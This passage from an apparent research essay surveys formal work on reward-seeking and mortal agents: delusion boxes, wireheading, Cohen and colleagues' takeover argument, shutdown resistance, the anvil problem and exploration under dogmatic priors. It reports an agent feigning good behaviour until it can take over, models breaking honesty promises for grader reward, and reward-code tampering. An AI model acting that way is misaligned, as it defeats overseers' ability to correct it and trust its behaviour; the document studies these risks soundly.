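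In their conclusion, Ring and Orseau describe all three agents as "mere survival agents". This seems too strong for the goal-seeking agent, which can reach its goal only once. If faking the goal takes four steps, the agent needs to survive for four steps. After that, it has no reason to stay alive, because living longer brings no more utility.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau again allow only one replacement program, which here passes the world's real percepts through the box unchanged. While the agent keeps its code, it can predict its own fake percepts perfectly. If it loses the code, it faces a complicated world and makes many errors, so it has a reason to survive. Yet to protect itself, the agent has to look at the real world, which leads to the same errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect the agent will find the box quite appealing anyway.

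The error bound limits how much this prediction-seeking agent can lose. In an environment with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a predictor makes only about 1,000 errors and is right almost all the time after that. Over a horizon of a million steps, losing its code would therefore reduce the agent's utility by about a thousandth, whereas a reward-seeking agent that lost its code at the start would lose all of its utility.

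### Telling the message from its meaning

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without giving the agent a box. Its idealised agent has to learn its goal from the rewards it observes. The paper finds that the agent can never determine from those rewards whether its goal is the reward itself or the state of the world that the reward was supposed to indicate.

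The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the same work, mentions the paper's example of a "magic box". Suppose the box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera shows the number to the agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward becomes 1, the first hypothesis is wrong. No such test could count against the second, since the agent can observe only the reward that reaches it.

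If the agent accepts the second hypothesis, it should control what the camera sees. To get from there to a catastrophe for humanity, Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* relies on six assumptions from the paper:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them.
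3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. An experiment that would separate this hypothesis from the intended one is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

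Under the first four assumptions, the agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. The last two concern whether it could do so against human resistance. All are judgements of plausibility, and the essay describes ways they could fail. The third would probably fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. The fifth might fail if the AI and its operator were sealed in a room together until the end of each task, because one could then argue that the agent couldn't reach its own reward.

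A short planning horizon, or myopia, threatens the fourth assumption because a failed experiment takes up a larger share of the reward the agent is planning for. In the earlier example, an agent that planned 100 steps ahead would spend one step trying the delusion box if it thought the chance of success was above 1%. If it planned only two steps ahead, it would lose half its reward in a failed attempt, and would try the box only if it thought the chance was above one third.

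An agent can also violate the second assumption by being pessimistic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares an ordinary Bayesian agent with one that judges each policy by the worst case among its sufficiently plausible hypotheses. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 under both hypotheses about the camera, while wireheading earns 1 under one of them and 0 under the other, because it would displease the operators. The Bayesian agent benefits from trying wireheading once to learn which hypothesis is right. The pessimistic agent values wireheading at 0, so it never tries it. Wyeth and Hutter's pessimism wouldn't prevent this experiment, because it applies only to missing probability.

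Cohen doesn't expect such exceptions to be enough. Intending to err on the side of optimism, Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent from developers who aren't trying to avoid the problem would happen to violate at least one assumption. If many groups build such agents, the argument needs only one that satisfies all six. No data support the 10% figure, and readers who find the assumptions less plausible than Cohen does have little reason to accept it.

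### Protecting the reward instead of the agent

Cohen and colleagues' argument leads back to self-preservation. According to the article in The Conversation, an agent that controls its reward will never finish securing it, since it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. The value of 0.09 in the table above shows why an agent with a long horizon might care about such remote dangers. The agent would also compete with people for energy, whether or not it was hostile to them.

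*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if people would switch the agent off on discovering that it had tampered with its reward, the agent should behave well until it has a workable plan for taking over. The reward it could give itself after taking over is so large that, until then, it might pursue reward only to avoid suspicion.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalises these incentives. It proves three results about an agent that maximises discounted reward but can't observe the full state of the world. The agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more, it tampers with its reward, and in some environments its only optimal policy leads to catastrophe. These results follow largely from the assumptions. The first follows almost directly from the definition of an optimal agent. The second assumes that tampering yields more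 than any legitimate reward. The proof of the third constructs an environment where the agent can reach a valuable resource only through a catastrophic state.

In these arguments, the agent may preserve something other than itself. Cohen's essay considers an agent that plans as if nobody could ever press its off switch, and so has no reason to guard it. Such an agent might still start a second program to secure the reward channel, and that program would keep running after people switched the original off. It would then be protecting the reward signal of a computer that might no longer be running. The survival agent would never accept this outcome, which is possible only because the world contains a successor that Statement 6 excludes.

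### Do trained systems aim at reward?

Ring and Orseau's agents, like AIXI, maximise reward or some other utility by definition. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning is not defined this way, and the main reply to Cohen and colleagues is that it may not aim at reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits Alex Turner (2022) with observing that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward or representing it internally.

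Turner argues that reward during training changes the network so that the computations that preceded the reward become more likely in similar situations. If a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move the arm. The robot might later learn that a button produces the reward, but knowing this doesn't by itself give it a motive to press the button. It may even have a motive not to, since pressing the button would train it to care about the button and neglect the rubbish. The argument is weaker for language models, as Turner has since accepted, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

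Cohen agrees that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, without ever trying to get reward. But an agent might instead have to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, work out what causes reward, and act to cause more of it. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately optimising reward, and expects an agent that had found the strategy effective in new games to try it elsewhere.

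The example shows that a generally capable agent must be able to learn from reward, but not what the agent will do with that ability. A person can learn the aim of an unfamiliar game by watching the score and still have no interest in editing the file where the score is stored. Cohen's last step, from games to everything else, is a prediction about how training generalises that only experiments can test.

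The two sides also disagree about humans, who learn from rewards in the brain but mostly don't devote their lives to triggering them. Cohen replies that humans are not pure reinforcement learners, because many of their desires are innate. People can feel sexual attraction, for example, before any experience that could have reinforced it. If Cohen is right, we can learn little from humans about an agent whose goals all come from reward.

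Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment that bears on the dispute. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards will behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the two disagree. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers, so that the models would have no example of an AI's behaviour to imitate.

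They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
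|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although it was stronger in some than in others. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

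This is good evidence against a strong form of the reply, that reinforcement learning would not produce models that act on their beliefs about reward. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for training environments that are easier to cheat in and ones that are harder. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which suggests the representation was contributing to its performance.

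The results are less relevant to the delusion box because the o3 models did what they believed the grader would reward, whereas an agent with a delusion box replaces the grade itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, which interferes with how the reward is measured, from other kinds of reward hacking, which exploit a measurement that works as designed but captures the goal badly. Better measurement would help with these other kinds, but preventing wireheading requires that the agent can't control its reward signal. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave it access to the code for its own reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials.

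The o3 results also don't show why the models follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which pursues approval to protect something else, for example by avoiding modification. Their method can't tell the two apart. Ring and Orseau's agent is terminal, and stays alive to keep its reward. An instrumental reward-seeker whose goal is to avoid modification would instead earn reward to survive unchanged, so it would have no use for a delusion box unless the box also deceived the people who decide whether to modify it.

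## Can such an agent learn that it is mortal?

AIμ knows in advance which actions would kill it. AIXI has to estimate the danger from experience, and it has experience only of steps it survived. Martin and colleagues prove that this biases what it learns, since each danger it survives makes it more confident that there was no danger. According to an older objection, the anvil problem, AIXI can't even grasp that an object could destroy it, because its definition places it outside the world.

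### What surviving teaches the agent

An environment is safe if no probability is missing after any history and action, and risky otherwise. By Theorem 9, if the true environment μ is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. This happens because the mixture's probability for each percept converges to the true one. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the mixture's do too in the limit, which leaves no probability for death.

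Theorem 10 covers risky environments. It compares μ with its normalised version, μ_norm, which we can call its safe twin. The twin gives the possible percepts the same relative probabilities as μ but always delivers one of them. When a percept arrives, μ had given it 1 − L times the probability that the twin gave it, where L is the chance of death at that step. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of μ against its twin by 1 − L:

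odds after n steps = starting odds × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₙ).

The factor is the same whichever percept the agent receives. A step without risk doesn't change the odds, and each danger the agent survives lowers them. The odds can never rise, because only the agent's death would be evidence for μ, and the agent can't update after it dies.

Suppose the environment rolls a die each round and ends the interaction on a six, so L is 1/6. AIXI starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of this deadly game over its safe twin, as it would if the twin took three more bits to describe. If we ignore all other environments, its beliefs change as follows:

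| Rounds survived | Odds of deadly game to safe twin | Estimated chance of dying next round | Share of players of the deadly game still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 14.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 12.1% | 33% |
| 12 | 0.90 | 7.9% | 11% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 1.3% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.0009 | 0.015% | 0.01% |

The real chance of dying is 16.7% in every row. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that knew this would play another round only if the extra reward for playing were more than 20 times the reward for staying safe. After 25 rounds, AIXI's estimate of the risk is so low that it would play for an extra reward of about 1.3 times the reward for staying safe.

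This requires the safe twin to be on the agent's list. AIXI's list includes it whenever μ is computable. An AIξ agent whose list contained only the deadly game would always estimate the risk at 1/6.

### Is it a mistake to infer safety from survival?

Suppose 900 agents play, 800 in the deadly game and 100 in the harmless one, to match the starting odds. After 12 rounds, about 90 of the 800 are still alive, along with all of the 100. A survivor therefore has a 47% chance of being in the deadly game, the same probability AIXI assigns at that point. After 25 rounds, about 8 of the 800 remain. The inference is therefore sound on average, provided the starting odds were reasonable.

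The agent's growing belief that it is safe looks like a mistake only if we already know that it is in the deadly game. In that game, every survivor's beliefs move steadily away from the truth. Martin and colleagues attribute this to an "observation selection effect", meaning that the agent experiences only the histories in which it stays alive.

Survival is evidence that the game is harmless, even though the agent could not have observed anything else. Of the 108 or so agents alive after 25 rounds, 100 are in the harmless game. An agent that ignored its survival would keep its odds at 8 to 1, and most surviving agents that did this would be wrong about which game they were in.

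Watching other players die wouldn't change the odds between the twins either, because both predict those deaths equally well and differ only on whether the agent itself will receive another percept. The agent's caution depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the world with an exception that keeps the agent alive. If the exception took 20 bits, the starting odds would be about a million to one against it, and the agent would reach even odds only after surviving 76 rounds. About one player in a million would still be alive by then. The exception can't take many more bits in a complicated world than in a simple one, because a single general instruction to normalise turns any computable μ into its twin.

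### What "with probability 1" means for an agent that will die

By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimated chance of dying also goes to 0 in a computable risky environment, for any sequence of actions, "with μ-probability 1". But in the deadly game, the chance of surviving n rounds is (5/6)ⁿ, so endless survival has μ-probability 0. A limit as time goes to infinity makes sense only for histories that never end. Read literally, the theorem would then require a set of histories with probability 0 to have probability 1. We can avoid this contradiction by reading it as a claim that the endless histories where the estimate doesn't go to 0 have total probability 0, but in this game the set of all endless histories also has probability 0.

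The theorem is more informative when the agent has a positive chance of living forever. Suppose the risk of death is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The agent survives forever with probability one half, and if it does, its estimate of the risk goes to 0 with probability 1. The real risk also goes to 0, so the estimate becomes accurate. More generally, if endless survival has positive probability, then an agent that survives forever has, with probability 1, faced risks with a finite sum, and such risks must go to 0. So under μ, the probability is 0 that the agent survives forever and its estimate goes to 0 while the real risk does not.

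The proof supports a better statement, which is that the estimate goes to zero with μ_norm-probability 1, that is, on almost every history the safe twin could generate. In the deadly game, using μ_norm-probability amounts to conditioning on survival, because every history carries the same risk. Martin and colleagues bound the total squared error between the mixture and the safe twin, averaged over the histories that μ produces, by the same total averaged over the histories that μ_norm produces. That second total is at most K(μ_norm) × ln 2, so the error must go to zero on almost all of the histories that μ_norm produces.

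The two conditions differ when some percepts carry a higher risk of death than others. Suppose A and B are equally likely at each step, and the agent has a 10% risk of death after an A and a 50% risk after a B. Agents that last a long time will have seen an A about 64% of the time, while the safe twin produces A only half the time. A mixture that learns from such a history comes to predict A with a probability of about 64%, so it doesn't converge to the safe twin. The probability it assigns to death still falls toward zero, because a world with 64% As and no deaths fits the history better than μ does.

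The finite version in the table is therefore more useful. Few agents survive 25 rounds, but those that do greatly underestimate the danger.

### "I will not die" and "I cannot die"

These theorems apply only to the actions the agent takes, a limit that Martin and colleagues illustrate with a cliff. The agent can walk safely along the top or jump to certain death. If it never jumps, the true environment and an otherwise identical one in which jumpers survive predict the same percepts, so the agent's experience never changes their relative odds.

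Suppose the agent starts with odds of 8 to 1 that the cliff is deadly, and walking gives a reward of 0.5 per step. In the safe twin, jumping leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. (Normalisation alone doesn't determine this, since it gives 0/0 after certain death.) Jumping then has an expected reward of 1/9 per step, which is less than 0.5, so the agent keeps walking. After a million steps, it is practically certain that it won't die, yet it still thinks that jumping would kill it with a probability of 8/9.

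The agent that risked the die came to believe the die could not kill it, while the agent on the cliff stays aware of the danger because it has never jumped. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI will never jump, but this depends on the starting weights. If AIXI gave the safe twin environment a probability above one half, it would jump at the first opportunity. Whether a mortal agent should risk such experiments is a separate problem.

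### The anvil problem

The discussion so far has assumed that AIXI has a reasonable hypothesis about its own death and only needs to weigh it correctly. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that it has no such hypothesis. The essay is a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and Rob B, who presents Bensinger's own arguments and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is called the anvil problem, after the worry that a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head.

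Bensinger's first argument starts from AIXI's built-in assumption that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses actions. If engineers attached a scanner that reads the agent's transistors, the agent could learn to predict its readings perfectly and still expect to go on thinking after an anvil had crushed the transistors. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or to see it better, as if a gritty lens had been removed.

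The second argument is that a program that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1. After a lifetime of 0s and 1s, the shortest programs that fit this history will therefore predict more 0s and 1s. Bensinger compares this with a person who has had a series of strange accidents with a toaster. No matter how bad the accidents were, the person won't conclude that trying to make toast again would end the universe.

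People also see others die and infer that they could die too. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't make this inference, because it doesn't regard itself as one of the things it observes. The same difficulty appears in the mathematics, where other players' deaths don't change the odds of the safe twin.

### Does AIXI need a concept of death?

Years later, the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's essay that AIXI does consider histories that end, since some programs on its list stop producing output. The probability of this eventually approaches zero, but Wyeth sees no reason it can't be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations.

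The argument from simplicity is also open to doubt. A short program for the robot's world might contain the laws of physics, a starting state, and a rule for finding the robot's camera and printing its signal. Once an anvil has destroyed the camera, the rule might search forever, or print a blank image and a reward of 0 at every step. The program would need an extra rule for the pictures to continue. A commenter called Cyan similarly argued that programs which predict new experiences after the anvil hits have to treat one piece of hardware as special.

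Bensinger thinks that for every program that treats the agent as a physical object, simpler programs match the agent's record so far and then predict something unphysical. Neither side has a proof, and the answer may depend on the agent's experience and on the universal computer used to measure program length. Bensinger accepts that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

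By Theorem 5, replacing a silent program with one that prints blanks with a reward of 0 does not change AIXI's behaviour. The agent doesn't have to understand death as long as it predicts that its rewards will stop. Bensinger objects that a halting program describes the end of everything, whereas a real death leaves the rest of the world in place. This is a serious defect for an agent meant to care about what happens after its death, but AIXI values only its own rewards.

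Another commenter suggested how the agent might get the evidence it needs. Suppose it runs on several machines in different cities, which share their data. Whenever someone destroys one of them, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After losing several, it could extrapolate to losing the last. This seems a fair answer for the robot's sensors and motors, but it is weaker for the computation itself. The agent has never seen what happens when every copy stops, and a simple program might predict something different for that case.

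In the dialogue, Xia also proposes adding a special DEATH symbol and removing every program that prints anything else after it. This is nearly the same as the death-percept of Martin and colleagues. This rule makes death permanent if it comes, but Bensinger replies that it doesn't make death easier to predict. The agent has still never seen the symbol, so programs that use it are longer than programs that don't.

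### Teaching the agent to fear damage

Hutter answers that people believed for thousands of years in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine, so a false theory of the self need not lead to reckless behaviour. According to Wyeth's comments on Bensinger's essay, Hutter expects AIXI to learn to model its body by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their hand when they write.

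One objection to the comparison is that humans feel pain. People who can't feel it often injure themselves badly, whatever they believe about the soul. Young children also make dangerous mistakes, and survive partly because adults watch over them. The example of human dualists therefore supports the more modest conclusion that an agent with a false theory of itself can survive if it learns to avoid damage in some other way.

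Engineers could try to supply this teaching through the reward. In the dialogue, Xia suggests that a human supervisor lower AIXI's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil or wanders towards a volcano. Bensinger raises three problems:

1. The agent learns to predict what its supervisors consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unusual threat, it has no reason to avoid that threat.
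2. Small penalties don't teach it to fear an endless loss of reward. It might suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jump to find out.
3. It may notice that penalties come only when the supervisor's hand is near the button. It would then have a reason to test the cliff when nobody was there.

A numerical example illustrates the second problem. If ordinary life gives a reward of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, death lowers the agent's value by 0.5, while a single step with a reward of 0 lowers it by only 0.005. To be as bad as death, a one-step penalty would have to take away 50 units of reward. Bensinger accepts that a penalty of this size would keep the agent from jumping, but expects fear of it to dominate everything else the agent does. That would be a problem for a robot that rescues climbers, for example, because it has to work near cliffs.

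Pain sensors in the robot's body would largely solve the third problem, since they would work whether or not anyone was watching. They would help with unfamiliar dangers only if those dangers hurt the agent before killing it. The agent might generalise well from painful experiences, as Xia insists, but it could not learn from an anvil that killed it without warning.

### An agent that checks its own past actions

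Wyeth and Hutter traced the anvil problem more specifically to how AIXI treats actions it didn't choose. AIXI's original definition doesn't cover histories containing such actions. The obvious extension takes the recorded actions as given and plans the best way to continue, like someone taking over a video game from a clumsy friend. The agent can learn about its environment from the earlier mistakes, but it doesn't learn that something can interfere with its own actions.

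In 2024, Wyeth described an alternative that ignores the recorded actions. At every step, the agent uses its percepts to recompute what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If the result differs from what its camera shows it doing, the agent has to attribute the difference to its environment. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

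The same essay describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot has decided ten times to carry a container out of such a room, and four times the radiation made it drop the container instead. The ordinary agent records six carries and four drops, so it learns that dropping containers breaks them and plans not to drop the next one. The hardened agent records ten decisions to carry, four of which ended in breakage, so it expects about a 40% chance of failure and may avoid the room.

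Suppose tampering replaces the agent's chosen actions according to a rule f, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let μ_f be the environment that receives the chosen action, changes it according to f, and then responds as μ would to the changed action. Wyeth's theorem states that a hardened agent whose actions are subject to f in μ receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI, free from tampering, would in μ_f. The two agents therefore have the same value. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is already among the environments AIXI considers, so AIXI can learn about the tampering as it would about any other feature of its environment.

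The theorem does not cover anvils, so Wyeth adds an informal argument. In it, engineers first interfere with the agent's hardware in harmless ways while the agent watches. The agent learns that physical contact with a certain box changes what its body does, and infers that crushing the box would change its body's behaviour permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 from then on. Ockham's razor favours this inference, but nobody has proved that the agent will make it or established how much harmless tampering it would need to see first.

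The result also assumes that the tampering affects only the agent's actions. Its memory of its percepts and the calculation that reconstructs its choices must stay intact, although a real anvil would destroy both. A physical machine could only approximate this calculation. If it later gained computing power, it might mistake some of its earlier, poorer choices for tampering and conclude that more computing power would prevent such tampering. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether the machine would reach this conclusion.

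### Predicting actions as well as percepts

Another approach lets the agent predict its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which applies a universal mixture to a single sequence of actions and percepts. The agent can then consider the possibility that the same physical laws produce both what it sees and what it does.

The agent's actions are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so the usual guarantees of learning don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions. Their environment is about the simplest possible: each percept copies the action before it. They adapt the earlier theorem about even bits that repeat odd ones to prove that, for some action sequences, joint AIXI never learns to predict these percepts reliably.

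The error is again in the missing probability. If we interpret that probability as a chance of death, joint AIXI could keep expecting to die in a perfectly safe world. Theorem 9 rules this out for ordinary AIXI, so joint AIXI, which models its own actions, can be worse at judging its mortality.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalising the mixture fixes the learning problem for deterministic environments. As long as the interaction never ends, the normalised agent comes to predict the percepts of any such environment on its list, even if an adversary chooses the actions. But normalisation also removes the gap, so this agent could represent death only as a state with percepts of its own. They leave open whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, and whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce the sequences that cause the problem.

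With a reflective oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, which removes the basic mismatch. Wyeth combines such an oracle with joint prediction in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. This agent plans only one step ahead and predicts what it will do afterwards, so it doesn't assume it will always be in control. In the radiation example, it could learn directly that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms.

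The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself when it should. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, the agent jumps in only if it thinks it's more likely than not to swim, so it may never learn that it would have swum. An ordinary planner would plan to jump and then swim, but it can't account for radiation in its circuits. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough initial self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, then added a note that the proof is currently broken and the theorem is probably false as stated.

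*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops joint prediction on a larger scale. Its agents consider whole "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents whose list of universes contains the true one, so their predictions, including those about themselves, converge to the truth. It also offers an alternative construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor.

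The approach partly answers Bensinger's complaint that AIXI learns nothing about itself from others. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours simpler hypotheses will favour those in which similar agents behave alike. The paper uses this mainly to explain cooperation, such as when an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy can expect the copy to make the same choice. Extending the reasoning to damage seems natural, but it would need its own proof because the agent will never have seen its own actions stop. It would have to see an anvil stop its copy and infer that an anvil would stop it too.

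Reflective oracles also affect how these models can represent death. Wyeth explains that a program with access to the oracle always yields complete conditional probabilities. Death would therefore have to be a state in the universe rather than missing probability, with whatever percepts and rewards that state provides. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduced a new safety laboratory in July 2026, still listed as open questions both the choice of normalisation and how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves.

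### An agent that its environment computes

All these agents are still computed outside the environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove this remaining separation in two stages. The first keeps the outside device from their earlier model but lets the environment rewrite the agent's memory as well as its code. In this setting, no reward-seeking agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1.

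In the second stage, the environment runs the code too. The separate exchange of actions and percepts disappears, and all that remains is a region of the world whose contents change from step to step. If πₜ stands for those contents at step t, the value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over everything the region could contain next, ρ gives the probability of each possibility, and u is the utility. The only free choice is the initial program π₁, whose length the designers limit to a fixed number of bits, and the world determines what happens after that.

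Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average, and it may need to observe and dodge the gliders. The rest of the agent can change freely, whereas any change to the code of their earlier survival agent counted as death.

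This changes the question of whether the agent can learn that it is mortal. Its mortality is now part of the world that ρ describes, and whoever selects the initial program takes it into account. The program might contain a detailed model of its own destruction, or only a reflex to move away from gliders. Orseau and Ring say that the best agent will deal with self-reference as much as is optimal in its environment.

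The difficult part is then finding the program. Orseau and Ring admit that they have little insight into ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but concludes that it isn't the basis of a solution for agents that evolve within their environment. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. The formula ranks programs by how well they do, including how well they avoid being destroyed, but doesn't explain how a program could learn from its own experience to do this.

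## Can a mortal agent explore enough to learn its task?

An action the agent has never tried might lead to the highest possible reward, or it might be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the two rewards are 1 and 0, no agent can guarantee an expected reward above ½.

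A patient agent will try almost any experiment it can recover from, but patience doesn't make it more willing to try one that could kill it. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead will try the delusion box for little more than a 1% chance of success, because it loses only one step's reward if the attempt fails. But suppose a familiar action gives 0.5 per step, while an untried one gives 1 per step forever with probability p and otherwise kills the agent. The agent will then try the new action only if p is above 50%, whatever its discount factor γ.

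### Agents that stop exploring

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that the survival agent, which values only the preservation of its original code, will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step, while action 1 is harmless. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it will never discover if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful.

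The decision is reasonable given what the agent believes. Action 1 seems to guarantee survival at every step, which is the maximum utility, so action 0 could help only if that belief were wrong, for example if action 0 had become the only protection against some new threat. Unless the agent finds this likely enough to risk a step of survival, it keeps choosing action 1 and gets no evidence about whether action 0 is still dangerous.

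Exploration can also end when there is no danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) has an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that the change never comes and ¼ that it has already happened, and spreads the rest over later steps. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at the start and returning to action 0 if the reward is 0 is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying action 1. If the change comes at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on.

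### A prior that permits only one policy

The agent in that example at least started with reasonable beliefs. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's starting weights can make it follow any computable policy, however bad, as long as the policy yields a little reward. They call such weights a dogmatic prior.

Take a computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Then choose a small number ε and form a new mixture:

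ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because ξ keeps a positive weight and includes every environment on AIXI's list. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so its experience never changes their relative weights, and the share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π yields no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. This proves Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7, that the action π prescribes is the only optimal one as long as the value of π in ξ is above ε.

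For example, let ε be 0.1, and suppose that doing nothing gives 0.15 per step while the agent's real task would give 1. The agent is about 91% sure that any departure from doing nothing leads to hell, so it values a departure at 0.091 at most and does nothing forever. If the reward for doing nothing fell to 0.05, the agent would eventually depart if ξ gave some departure a value above 0.55.

By Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues, the agent would behave the same way if ν stopped sending percepts after a departure. A mistaken expectation of death is therefore enough to keep the agent from its task.

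The dogmatic prior needs a universal computer on which a program that punishes departures from π is much shorter than one that rewards them with heaven. On an ordinary universal computer, the two programs take about as many bits, so their effects should roughly cancel out. Leike and Hutter describe choices that produce the dogmatic prior as unlucky or adversarial, but no theorem rules them out. For prediction alone, changing the universal computer adds at most a constant number of errors. AIXI has no similar guarantee, because it can avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs.

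### Agents that try everything

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that extra exploration can alleviate bad priors. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Because the true environment never loses all its weight, the agent keeps picking it from time to time.

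The usual standard for such agents is asymptotic optimality. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1,

where V* is the best value any policy could achieve in ν from the current history h. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to 0 on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem of 2011 excludes the strong form for deterministic policies, but an agent called Inq achieves it by exploring at random times, provided that the discount is geometric or similar. Thompson sampling achieves the weak form.

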